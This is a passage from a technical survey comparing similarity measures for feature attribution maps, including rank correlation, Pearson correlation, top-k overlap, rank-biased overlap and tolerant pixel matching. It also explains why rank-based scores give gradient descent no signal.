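So two maps that agree exactly on the ten most important features can have a much lower rank correlation than two maps with no top-ten features in common. The low value in the first row correctly describes the whole ranking, but few people reading a heat map care about the order of the faint pixels.

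The problem grows with the number of features. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If two maps rank the same 1,000 pixels at the top in the same order and the rest at random, tau is about 0.04 and rho is about 0.06. A rank correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that two pixel maps highlight different places.

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), which tests the stability of LIME on text, rejects both coefficients partly because they give the top features no extra weight. One remedy is to compute tau over only the top K features, as *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) does, but this requires choosing K and deciding how to handle features that appear in only one of the two lists.

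Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) judge Kendall's tau more harshly in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, but they use a different formula. They replaced words in a text until the similarity between the old and new LIME explanations fell below 30%. They succeeded on at least 95% of texts when they measured similarity with "Kendall", against 14% to 18% with Spearman's footrule, the sum of the distances that features move in the ranking. They call Kendall useless for this purpose.

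However, the formula they print counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. Moving the last of six words to the top changes all six positions, so the lists would count as completely different. But only 5 of the 15 pairs of words change order, so the usual tau is 0.33. If their code follows the printed formula, the extreme sensitivity comes from that formula, and we can infer little about Kendall's tau from the result.

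### Low agreement between methods on text

The tail became a point of dispute in research on language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance. They trained networks on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each input, they computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each of two other maps: the absolute gradient, and the change in output when each word is removed in turn (leave-one-out).

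In Jain and Wallace's main model, a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions), the average Kendall tau across datasets and classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out scores. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, the tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's correlations are lower because its internal representation of each word also carries information about the words around it.

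Many of the weak correlations were statistically significant, mostly because of the length of the texts. For unrelated rankings, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.17 with 19 words, the average length in one of their sets of movie reviews, and 0.014 with 2,188 words, the average length of their hospital records on anemia. A tau of 0.05 would be significant in a record of that length, even though the two rankings would put 47.5% of the word pairs in opposite orders.

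Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to tau, but argue that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, that correlation was still more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out. They add that noise alone wouldn't explain why attention agreed so much better with the other measures in the simpler network.

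This shows that having many irrelevant words doesn't automatically produce low values, but not that the methods disagree about the important words. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may well rank the unimportant words similarly, which would raise tau just as noise in that ranking would lower it. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention agrees strongly with the other measures on the top k words.

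Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). According to Meister and colleagues, one of its arguments is that a weak correlation doesn't rule out attention as an explanation, because the measures attention is compared with aren't ground truth either.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) then checked whether those other measures agree with each other. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT traces the difference between the outputs for the actual input and a reference input back to the features. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT, so the averages exclude those two pairs.

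On 500 texts from each of five datasets, the average tau between these methods was 0.43 for a BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. Agreement also varied by task. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 on short movie reviews with the BiLSTM, and 0.29 on deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement is the wrong test of a good explanation, and that without a known correct ranking, rank correlation only measures whether two rankings are similar. If agreement were the test, at most one of the methods could be close to correct for DistilBERT.

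Their follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), illustrates the tail problem with heat maps that several methods produced for one movie review. The maps highlight roughly the same words, and almost all of them mark "technically" as important, but the average tau between them is 0.01.

### The case for Pearson correlation

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that rank correlation is at fault and that researchers should use Pearson correlation for such comparisons. Small differences between scores can reorder the tail, and also the top words if their scores are similar. They argue that the important question is whether two methods give similar importance to the same words.

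Their example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One map gives the first six words scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.06, and gives "great" 1.00. The other gives the first six words the same scores in reverse, and gives "great" 0.80. Kendall's tau is -0.43 and Pearson's r is 0.99. Both maps show that "great" decided the prediction, so r seems to describe their similarity better.

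But r = 0.99 depends entirely on "great". Without it, both r and tau are -1. Pearson correlation is high because it gives the other six words almost no weight. This is useful if only one word matters, but it can hide disagreement about the second most important word. If two seven-word maps both give the same word 1.00, each gives a different second word 0.30, and all other scores are zero, r is still 0.89.

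Calling the differences in the tail "noise" is also questionable. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT involve no random sampling, so rerunning either method would not change its scores for "old" and "movie". The differences between these scores are real, even if they are too small to matter to a reader.

For the main experiment, Jukić and colleagues used a BiLSTM and DistilBERT on four datasets: SUBJ (subjective and objective sentences), SST (short movie reviews), TREC (types of question) and IMDB (long movie reviews). They compared the same methods as Neely and colleagues except LIME, which would have taken too long on the full test sets, and averaged the results over five training runs. r was higher than tau in every comparison except DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP on the BiLSTM, where both were 1. Jukić and colleagues consider the higher values the better estimate of agreement.

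A higher score isn't evidence of a better measure, though. In *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021), attention weights and saliency scores had a tau of about 0.05 for most test images and a cosine similarity above 0.7. That cosine similarity may not reflect any agreement, because unrelated maps can have a cosine of 0.75, as the previous section showed.

Kendall's tau is also lower than r by construction for well-behaved data. Suppose the scores in two maps follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. For any two features, the differences between their scores in the two maps are also jointly normal with correlation $r$. The probability that both differences are positive is then $\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin r$, and the probability that both are negative is the same. Adding these gives the share of concordant pairs, and converting the share to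 tau gives the relation in Xu and colleagues:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r.$$

At r = 0.5, for example, tau is 0.33. Spearman's rho stays much closer to r. For large maps, rho is $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$, which is 0.48 at r = 0.5.

The next table applies the relation to the results that Jukić and colleagues report for DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP. The expected values are new calculations and don't appear in their paper.

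| Model and dataset | Reported r | Tau expected from r | Reported tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM, SUBJ | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| BiLSTM, TREC | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

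In the first two rows, the relation accounts for the whole gap between r and tau, so there is no sign that tau was lower for a given r on those maps than it would be on normally distributed data. In the other rows, it accounts for more than half of the gap. The comparison is rough because attribution scores aren't normally distributed and the reported values are averages over many texts.

The tail problem would lead us to expect the remaining gap on IMDB, since long reviews contain many irrelevant words. But there is also a gap on TREC, where the questions are short, so length can't be the whole explanation. For Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the BiLSTM, tau was slightly higher on three of the four datasets than the relation predicts.

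The disagreement between methods that started the dispute remains under a different coefficient. Averaged over all pairs of methods, r for DistilBERT was only 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the dataset. Neely and colleagues also mention in their follow-up that Pearson and Spearman correlations gave results similar to Kendall's.

Jukić and colleagues suspected that the methods disagreed because the networks' internal representations of different words were too alike, and tested two training penalties to counter this. One, called tying, keeps each word's representation close to its input embedding, the vector that stands for the word before the network processes it. Tying raised both coefficients on every dataset and both models. On short movie reviews with DistilBERT, tau rose from 0.15 to 0.33 and r from 0.28 to 0.60. They also found, using r, that the methods agreed less on texts the model learned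 easily than on ambiguous ones. They suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its label that small changes hardly affect the prediction, which leaves gradient-based methods with little to measure.

The other penalty, called conicity, pushes the representations of the words in a text away from their average. With this penalty, the BiLSTM's explanations on IMDB agreed more as measured by tau (0.47 to 0.52) but less as measured by r (0.72 to 0.64). On SUBJ, they agreed less by tau (0.52 to 0.48) but more by r (0.66 to 0.70). The arcsine relation can't explain this, because it implies that tau and r always rise and fall together.

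## Overlap of the k most important features

Top-k overlap is the share of one map's k highest-scoring features that are also among the k highest of the other. Write $S_k$ and $T_k$ for the two sets of features. Then

$$O_k = \frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{k}.$$

The order of the features outside the top k doesn't affect this score, so the main objection to rank correlation doesn't apply to it. The order within the top k doesn't affect it either.

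Some papers use the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one of the sets. If the sets share $m$ features, the index is $m/(2k-m)$, which equals $O_k/(2-O_k)$. For the six-feature maps A and B:

| k | Top k in A | Top k in B | Overlap | Jaccard index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
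| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 6 | all | all | 1 | 1 |

For a single pair of maps, the overlap and the Jaccard index determine each other, but the Jaccard index is lower except at 0 and 1. Burger and colleagues decided that an explanation had changed using a 30% threshold on the Jaccard index, which corresponds to an overlap of 46%. Across many pairs, the average overlap does not determine the average Jaccard index. Two pairs with an overlap of 0.5 each have the same average overlap as one identical pair and one disjoint pair, but their average Jaccard index is 0.33 instead of 0.50.

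### The choice of k

The overlap of A and B is 0 at k = 1, 1 at k = 2 and 0.50 at k = 4. The most defensible cutoff is k = 2, because the scores in both maps fall from 0.30 to 0.10 after the second feature. At k = 4, the cutoff lies between scores of 0.05 and 0.03, so the result depends on how the low-scoring features are ordered.

Real maps often have no such gap, and in that case the method's own noise should limit k. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs an attribution method several times on the same input to measure how far down the ranking stays stable. SHAP did best on the datasets tested. The same procedure can pick out groups of features that stand clearly above the rest, which would give a cutoff based on the map itself. Noise matters particularly for LIME. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) warns that LIME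 explanations of the same document can vary enough between runs to affect the similarity score.

When scores tie at the cutoff, the overlap depends on how the software breaks the ties. If we set the tails of A and B to zero, four features tie for third place in each map. Software that breaks ties by storage order picks feature 3 both times and returns a top-3 overlap of 1. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024), a paper on search engine rankings, instead averages over every way of breaking the ties. Each tied feature then has a 1/4 chance of being in the top three of either map, so the expected number of shared features is 2 + 4 × 1/16 = 2.25, and the overlap is 0.75. By this rule, the zeroed map A also scores 0.75 against itself. The paper therefore offers another version that corrects for the information lost to ties, as tau-b does for Kendall's tau.

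### Agreement by chance

Two unrelated maps share some of their top features by luck. Suppose there are $d$ features and each map's top k is a random set. Each feature in $T_k$ has a probability of $k/d$ of also being in $S_k$, so the sets share $k^2/d$ features on average. Dividing by k gives an expected overlap of $k/d$. A chance-corrected score is

$$C_k = \frac{O_k - k/d}{1 - k/d},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. For A and B it is -0.20, 1, 0.33, -0.50 and -0.20 as k goes from 1 to 5. The overlap of 0.80 at k = 5 looked high, but random sets of five features out of six would average 0.83.

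$O_k$ is the cosine similarity of two masks, one for each map, that have a 1 for the map's top k features and a 0 for the others. $C_k$ is the Pearson correlation of the same masks.

The chance level varies widely between common image sizes. The table shows what an overlap of 0.40 is worth on each.

| Input | k | Number of scores | Chance level | Corrected score at an overlap of 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
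| 224 by 224 photograph | 1,000 | 50,176 | 2% | 0.39 |
| 28 by 28 handwritten digit | 100 | 784 | 13% | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 image, three values per pixel | 1,000 | 3,072 | 33% | 0.11 |

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs, each 32 pixels wide and high. If a researcher first merges the three colour values into one score per pixel, 1,024 scores remain. With k = 1,000, any two maps would then overlap by at least 97.6%.

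The formula also assumes that every feature is equally likely to reach the top k, which is often false. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. If a handwritten digit covers 150 of the 784 pixels, two maps whose top 100 pixels are drawn at random from those 150 will share about 67% of them, far above the 13% in the table. In such a case, $d$ should be the number of features that can score above zero.

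### The six measures of Krishna and colleagues

Krishna and colleagues based their measures on the interviews with 25 data scientists described earlier. All 25 worked for technology or financial companies in the United States, and 22 said they almost always use several attribution methods on the same prediction. They typically look at the top 5 to 10 features. Besides checking which features are on that list, their signs and their order, 16 of them compare particular features, for example to see whether salary matters more than credit score in a loan decision.

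Four of the resulting measures apply to the top k features, which Krishna and colleagues rank by magnitude. Feature agreement is the top-k overlap. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both position and sign match. The remaining two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any set of features the user selects. Rank correlation is Spearman's rho, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order.

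In the table below, the values for A and B use k = 3 for the first four measures and all six features for the last two. The chance levels are new calculations for k = 5 out of seven features, assuming that the rankings are unrelated and the signs match half the time.

| Measure | A and B | Chance level, 5 of 7 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.14 |
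| Sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | 0.37 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Sign agreement equals feature agreement for A and B because all their scores are positive. If the second score in B were -0.50, feature agreement would stay at 0.67 but sign agreement would drop to 0.33.

Rank agreement is strict. If one map lists features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other lists 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 0, because moving one feature to the top shifts all the others. The chance level of rank agreement is $1/d$ for any k, since each position has a $1/d$ chance of holding the same feature in both lists.

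The seven-feature case comes from one of the paper's main experiments. Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants, to predict whether a commercial algorithm would label a defendant high-risk. They then compared six attribution methods with k = 5. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be somewhat higher than the other measures, as we would expect from the chance levels alone. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

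The pattern of agreement between methods is more informative, because it held across all six measures, every k and every model. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with Input × Gradient, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Their formulas imply this pattern for a roughly linear model.

Rank agreement was lower on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features allow more possible rankings, and the agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 to 0.05. On news sentences, they set k to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. The plain gradient and Input × Gradient had a feature agreement of 0.61, or about 0.48 after correcting for chance. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but much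 of the disagreement may be about position in the ranking.

Krishna and colleagues also ran a survey to find out what people do when explanations conflict. They showed each of 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, five pairs of COMPAS explanations. In 68% of the answers, the respondent thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The 68% figure doesn't measure how common disagreement is, because the researchers chose the pairs to cover various levels of it.

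When respondents saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Input × Gradient 7.0% of the time when each was on offer. A third of their reasons were about the method's theory or publication date, and another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Only 32% were about whether the explanation itself looked plausible.

The 86% who had an arbitrary rule or no answer were 12 of the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of the 12 had a personal rule for choosing, and five had no way to decide. The other two people proposed measuring the faithfulness of the explanations.

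### Rank-biased overlap

Averaging the overlap over every k avoids having to choose a single k. For A and B, the average is (0 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.50 + 0.80 + 1)/6 = 0.66. It gives some extra weight to the top of the list, because the highest-ranked feature counts at every k and the lowest-ranked one only at the largest k.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed a version with adjustable weights, called rank-biased overlap (RBO). They designed it for search results, where two lists may contain different documents and nobody reads to the end. The formula is

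$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1} O_k.$$

The parameter $p$, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1. We can think of it as the probability that a reader who has reached one item goes on to the next. With $p = 0.5$, half of the weight is on the overlap at $k = 1$, a quarter is on the overlap at $k = 2$, and so on. With $p = 0.9$, the weights decline more slowly, and depths beyond 10 have 35% of the total.

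A and B have an RBO of 0.42 with p = 0.5, since their top features differ and this depth has the most weight. With p = 0.9, the answer depends on how the software handles depths beyond the sixth feature, which hold 53% of the weight:

| Treatment of depths beyond 6, with p = 0.9 | RBO of A and B |
| --- | --- |
| Count all six features as shared and keep dividing by k | 0.55 |
| Leave these depths out and rescale the weights | 0.62 |
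| Treat the overlap as 1 | 0.82 |

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) assumes that rankings continue indefinitely. This is reasonable for search engines, which rank very many documents, but an attribution map ends at its last feature. If the software treats the overlap past that point as 1, two completely reversed rankings of six features get an RBO of 0.68 at p = 0.9. So p should be small enough that most of the weight falls within the list, and papers should report how they treated the overlap past its end.

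RBO also changes more gradually than a single top-k score, which can take only k + 1 values. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* adopted RBO for LIME on text partly for this reason. The paper compared similarity measures on permuted lists, focusing on the top five features, and the alternatives returned zero similarity for over half of the permutations. RBO still gave a little weight to features just outside the top five.

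*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) applies these measures to rankings of training documents, which are used to identify the documents that led a language model to produce a given output. For each of 100 prompts, it ranks 100,000 documents in two ways. One ranking uses word overlap with the prompt and the model's response. The other estimates how much the response would change without the document, which takes far more computation.

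They avoided Spearman's rho because the bottom ranks would dominate it. For OLMo2-1B, a small open model, the rankings by word overlap and by influence shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. They also computed overlap with different cutoffs for the two lists, which can show an asymmetry that ordinary top-k overlap can't. Of the top 100 documents by word overlap, 34% were in the top 1,000 by influence, while 28% of the top 100 by influence were in the top 1,000 by word overlap.

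Anders and colleagues used RBO with p = 0.99 to compare prompts, and found almost complete agreement on some and none on others. They describe this setting as covering the top 100, although 37% of the weight is on depths greater than 100.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods of ranking documents using RBO, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Agreement between families of methods, such as gradients and word overlap, was low. They also grouped the methods by similarity under each measure. The groupings correlated at about 0.57 to 0.61, so the choice of measure affected which methods seemed alike.

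They also argue that methods with a low rank correlation can still agree strongly on pairs of documents. To test this, they used the difference between one method's scores for two documents to predict which document the other method ranks higher. But the predictor has only this one input and no constant term, so it can only keep or reverse the first method's order. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore means a tau of about 0.5 or -0.5 on a typical prompt. If the average correlation is still close to zero, positive and negative values must be cancelling out.

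### Matches a few pixels away

On images, neighbouring pixels usually show the same part of the same object, but top-k overlap gives no credit when two maps select adjacent pixels instead of the same one. How much this lowers the score depends on the shape of the highlighted region. Moving a solid 32 by 32 block of top pixels one pixel sideways leaves an overlap of 97%, while the same move leaves 0% for a vertical line one pixel wide. Krishna and colleagues considered top-k measures meaningless for single pixels and used them only on larger image segments.

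A similar problem arises with time series. Mercier and colleagues found that Dynamask, a method that learns which time steps to keep, had a low Jaccard index with the other methods. They blame its smoothing, which brings less important neighbouring time steps into the top 10%.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that exact matching has made attribution maps look more fragile than they are. They altered photographs of flowers with the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, who had used top-k overlap to demonstrate fragility. In Kamath and colleagues' examples, the overlap between the Integrated Gradients maps before and after the attack was only 0.04 to 0.45, although the highlighted pixels stayed on the flower.

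Their remedy, called LENS, counts a pixel as a match if the other map has a top-k pixel within $w$ pixels of it, including diagonally. Write $N_w(T_k)$ for all the pixels inside the square windows of width $2w+1$ around the top pixels of the new map. The two scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k},$$

where $S_k$ comes from the original image. With $w = 0$, both equal the ordinary overlap. For one flower, the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels was 0.14. A tolerance of one pixel raised precision to 0.37 and recall to 0.25, and a tolerance of two pixels raised them to 0.62 and 0.40.

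Precision and recall can differ because several pixels may match the same neighbour. Suppose the original map's top nine pixels form a 3 by 3 block, and the new map's top nine are the centre of that block and eight pixels far away. With $w = 1$, precision is 1 and recall is 1/9, so reporting only one of them could hide a large change.

Kamath and colleagues also propose spreading out the top pixels before comparing them. Their procedure picks the highest-scoring pixel, excludes the window around it, picks the highest of the rest, and repeats until it has k pixels. This keeps the k pixels from all coming from one small region. For the same flower, it raised precision to 0.93 and recall to 0.95, both measured with a tolerance of two pixels.

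They tested the measures on ResNet50, a standard image network, by randomly shifting every pixel of ImageNet photographs up or down by a small amount. The average scores for the top 1,000 pixels were:

| Attribution method | Exact overlap | Tolerance of 3 pixels | Tolerance of 3 pixels, spread-out pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
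| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

These increases are hard to interpret because tolerance also raises the chance level. A random pixel matches if it falls inside any of the windows, so the chance level is the share of the image that the windows cover. With a tolerance of three pixels, each window contains 49 pixels. If the top 1,000 pixels were scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image, a given pixel would be outside all the windows with probability $(1-0.02)^{49}$, or 0.37, so the chance level would be 63%, compared with 2% for exact overlap. Spacing the pixels more evenly would raise it further, because the windows would overlap less.

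If the top pixels were scattered like this, the chance-corrected score for Integrated Gradients would be 0.25 with exact matching and 0.24 with the tolerance, so the apparent gain in robustness would vanish. For the plain gradient, the corrected score would still rise, from 0.37 to 0.43. Real maps have clusters, which lower the chance level. In the extreme case, a solid 32 by 32 block covers only 3% of the image even with the tolerance, so a score of 0.71 would show real agreement. Reporting the covered share beside each score would show which case applies.

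On two sets of 28 by 28 images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, a tolerance of one pixel raised precision after the attack from about 40% to over 90%. With this tolerance, the chance level for 100 scattered pixels on such images would be about 71%, so the score corrected for chance would still roughly double. But a digit's strokes are only a few pixels wide, so a tolerant score can't distinguish a map that marks the stroke from one that marks its edge.

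Kamath and colleagues support their measure with a survey in which people saw a flower and two maps, one from the original image and one from an altered copy. They report that 70% of the results agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with exact overlap. However, they counted a result as agreeing with exact overlap only if the person preferred the original image's map. The 70% includes people who found the maps different but both relatable to the image, and people who preferred the altered image's map. The survey therefore suggests that many maps from altered images still looked reasonable, but it does not show that people saw the two maps as similar.

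It is also unclear how far a determined attacker could move the highlighted pixels. When Kamath and colleagues changed the attack to target the tolerant score directly, the attack became weaker, even by that score. They conclude that attacking such measures may require fundamentally different ideas. The high scores above therefore show robustness only to random noise and to attacks designed for other measures.

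## Why rank and overlap scores give gradient descent no signal

Gradient descent calculates how fast a score changes as each parameter changes, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that improves the score. For rank correlation and top-k overlap, that rate of change is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in one feature's attribution usually leaves the order of the features, and therefore the score, unchanged.

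### Flat stretches and jumps

Suppose we raise the third score in B from 0.02 and leave the other five alone.

| B's third score | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Top-3 overlap | Pearson's r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.020 | 0.371 | 0.067 | 0.67 | 0.750 |
| 0.029 | 0.371 | 0.067 | 0.67 | 0.752 |
| 0.031 | 0.429 | 0.200 | 0.67 | 0.752 |
| 0.051 | 0.543 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 0.756 |
| 0.099 | 0.543 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 0.759 |
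| 0.101 | 0.714 | 0.467 | 1 | 0.759 |

Spearman's rho stays at 0.371 until the third score passes feature 4's score of 0.03, then jumps to 0.429. Top-3 overlap doesn't change until the third score passes 0.10, when feature 3 replaces feature 6 among B's top three. Pearson's r changes smoothly throughout.

The jumps come from the way ranks work. A feature's rank is 1 plus the number of features that score higher:

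$$\mathrm{rank}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} H(b_j - b_i),$$

where $H(z)$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. *LapSum* (2025), a paper on smooth versions of ranking, writes ranks as the same kind of sum. The function $H$ is flat on both sides of zero, so its derivative is 0 except at a tie, where it is undefined. Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and top-k overlap depend on the scores only through such comparisons. Six features without ties can come in 720 orders, and each of these measures is constant as long as the order stays the same.

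*Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel et al., 2020) contrasts ranking with sorting, which does have useful derivatives. If B's highest score rises by 0.01, the first entry in the sorted list of scores also rises by 0.01. The sum of the three highest scores therefore has a gradient, but the list of the features with those scores does not.

This failure is easy to miss. PyTorch, a common library for training networks, returns ranks as whole numbers with no gradient attached. A program that adds Spearman's rho to an ordinary training loss will run without an error, but the extra term won't affect the weights.

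Measuring the slope of Spearman's rho over a larger step doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate depends on the step size. If we raise B's third score by 0.005, the estimate is 0. With a step of 0.011 it is 5.2, and with a step of 0.02 it is 2.9.

### The gradient of Pearson correlation

Pearson correlation has a gradient at every map that isn't constant. With $\tilde b$ for the centred map as before, write $a'$ and $b'$ for the two maps after centring and scaling to unit length. Then $r = \sum_i a'_i \tilde b_i / \|\tilde b\|$. A change in $b_i$ alters the numerator at the rate $a'_i$ and the length $\|\tilde b\|$ at the rate $b'_i$, so the quotient rule gives

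$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial b_i} = \frac{a'_i - r\,b'_i}{\|\tilde b\|}.$$

For A and B, r is 0.75 and the length of the centred B is 0.433.

| Feature | Centred, unit-length A | Centred, unit-length B | Gradient of r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | -0.62 |
| 3 | -0.15 | -0.34 | 0.23 |
| 4 | -0.27 | -0.32 | -0.08 |
| 5 | -0.32 | -0.27 | -0.26 |
| 6 | -0.34 | -0.15 | -0.52 |

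The gradient is positive for a feature whose score in A is higher than the best straight-line prediction from its score in B, and negative if it is lower. The largest prediction errors are usually among the features with the largest scores. Here features 1 and 2 account for 63% of the total absolute gradient. Feature 6 also has a fairly large gradient, because its score is 0.10 in B and only 0.02 in A.

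If we could adjust B's scores directly, following this gradient would also improve the measures that have no gradient of their own. Adding 0.12 times the gradient to B gives roughly (0.45, 0.43, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04). This raises r from 0.75 to 0.95, Spearman's rho from 0.37 to 0.83 and top-3 overlap from 0.67 to 1. Ivankay and colleagues rely on the measures improving together when they train on Pearson correlation as a proxy for Kendall's tau and top-k overlap. This is not guaranteed. In text experiments by Jukić and colleagues, one training penalty moved r and tau in opposite directions.

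The gradient's length is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/\|\tilde b\|$, so it depends on the scale of the map even though r doesn't. Dividing all of B's scores by 100 makes the gradient 100 times larger. Nearly flat maps can therefore produce very large gradients.

### Three requirements for training through a map

A differentiable score is not enough to train a model. Suppose $s$ is the similarity between the model's map $b$ and a fixed reference map, and $\theta$ is one of the model's weights. The chain rule gives

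$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial b_i}\,\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor $\partial s/\partial b_i$ is the gradient of the score, which is zero for rank-based scores and useful for Pearson correlation. The factor $\partial b_i/\partial\theta$ depends on the attribution method and must exist and be practical to compute. If the map is itself a gradient of the network, this factor is a second derivative of the network and can be zero even when everything else is smooth.

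Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the ranks in their objective with soft ranks, which are smooth approximations. They chose the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as attribution methods partly because both are differentiable, which backpropagation (the standard way of computing gradients in a network) requires.

LIME is less suitable, mostly because it takes a lot of computation and is noisy. For a fixed set of altered inputs, the coefficients of its linear model are a smooth function of the network's outputs, so one could in principle differentiate them with respect to the network's weights. But with 1,000 altered inputs per map and 64 examples per training step, each step would need 64,000 extra model evaluations, and the sampling noise would carry over into the gradient. Some versions of LIME also select a subset of features first, which is a discrete choice, like selecting a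 top-k set.

Different combinations fail for different reasons:

| What one wants to improve | By changing | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman's rho between plain gradient maps | the weights | the score has zero gradient |
| Pearson correlation between LIME maps | the weights | the method is costly and noisy |
| Pearson correlation between plain gradient maps of a ReLU network | the input | the network's second derivatives are zero |
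| The same correlation | the weights | none of these |

Second derivatives also take less computation than they might seem to, because training on a similarity score needs only a weighted sum of them, with weights $\partial s/\partial b_i$. One backward pass produces the map, and another through that calculation produces the sum. Computing all of a network's second derivatives with respect to an image would take one backward pass per input pixel, as Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*.

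### ReLU networks and the softplus substitution

The plain gradient map of a ReLU network changes in jumps, as ranks do. ReLU(z) is a straight line on either side of zero, so the class score of a network built from ReLUs and linear layers is linear within small regions of the input space, and its gradient is constant within each region. The derivative of the map with respect to the input is therefore zero inside each region, which gives gradient descent no signal when searching for a nearby input with a different map.

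An attribution map can have a zero derivative at an input and still change sharply a short distance away. The function $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has the gradient map (1, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). All the importance has moved to the other feature, although the derivative of the map is zero at both inputs.

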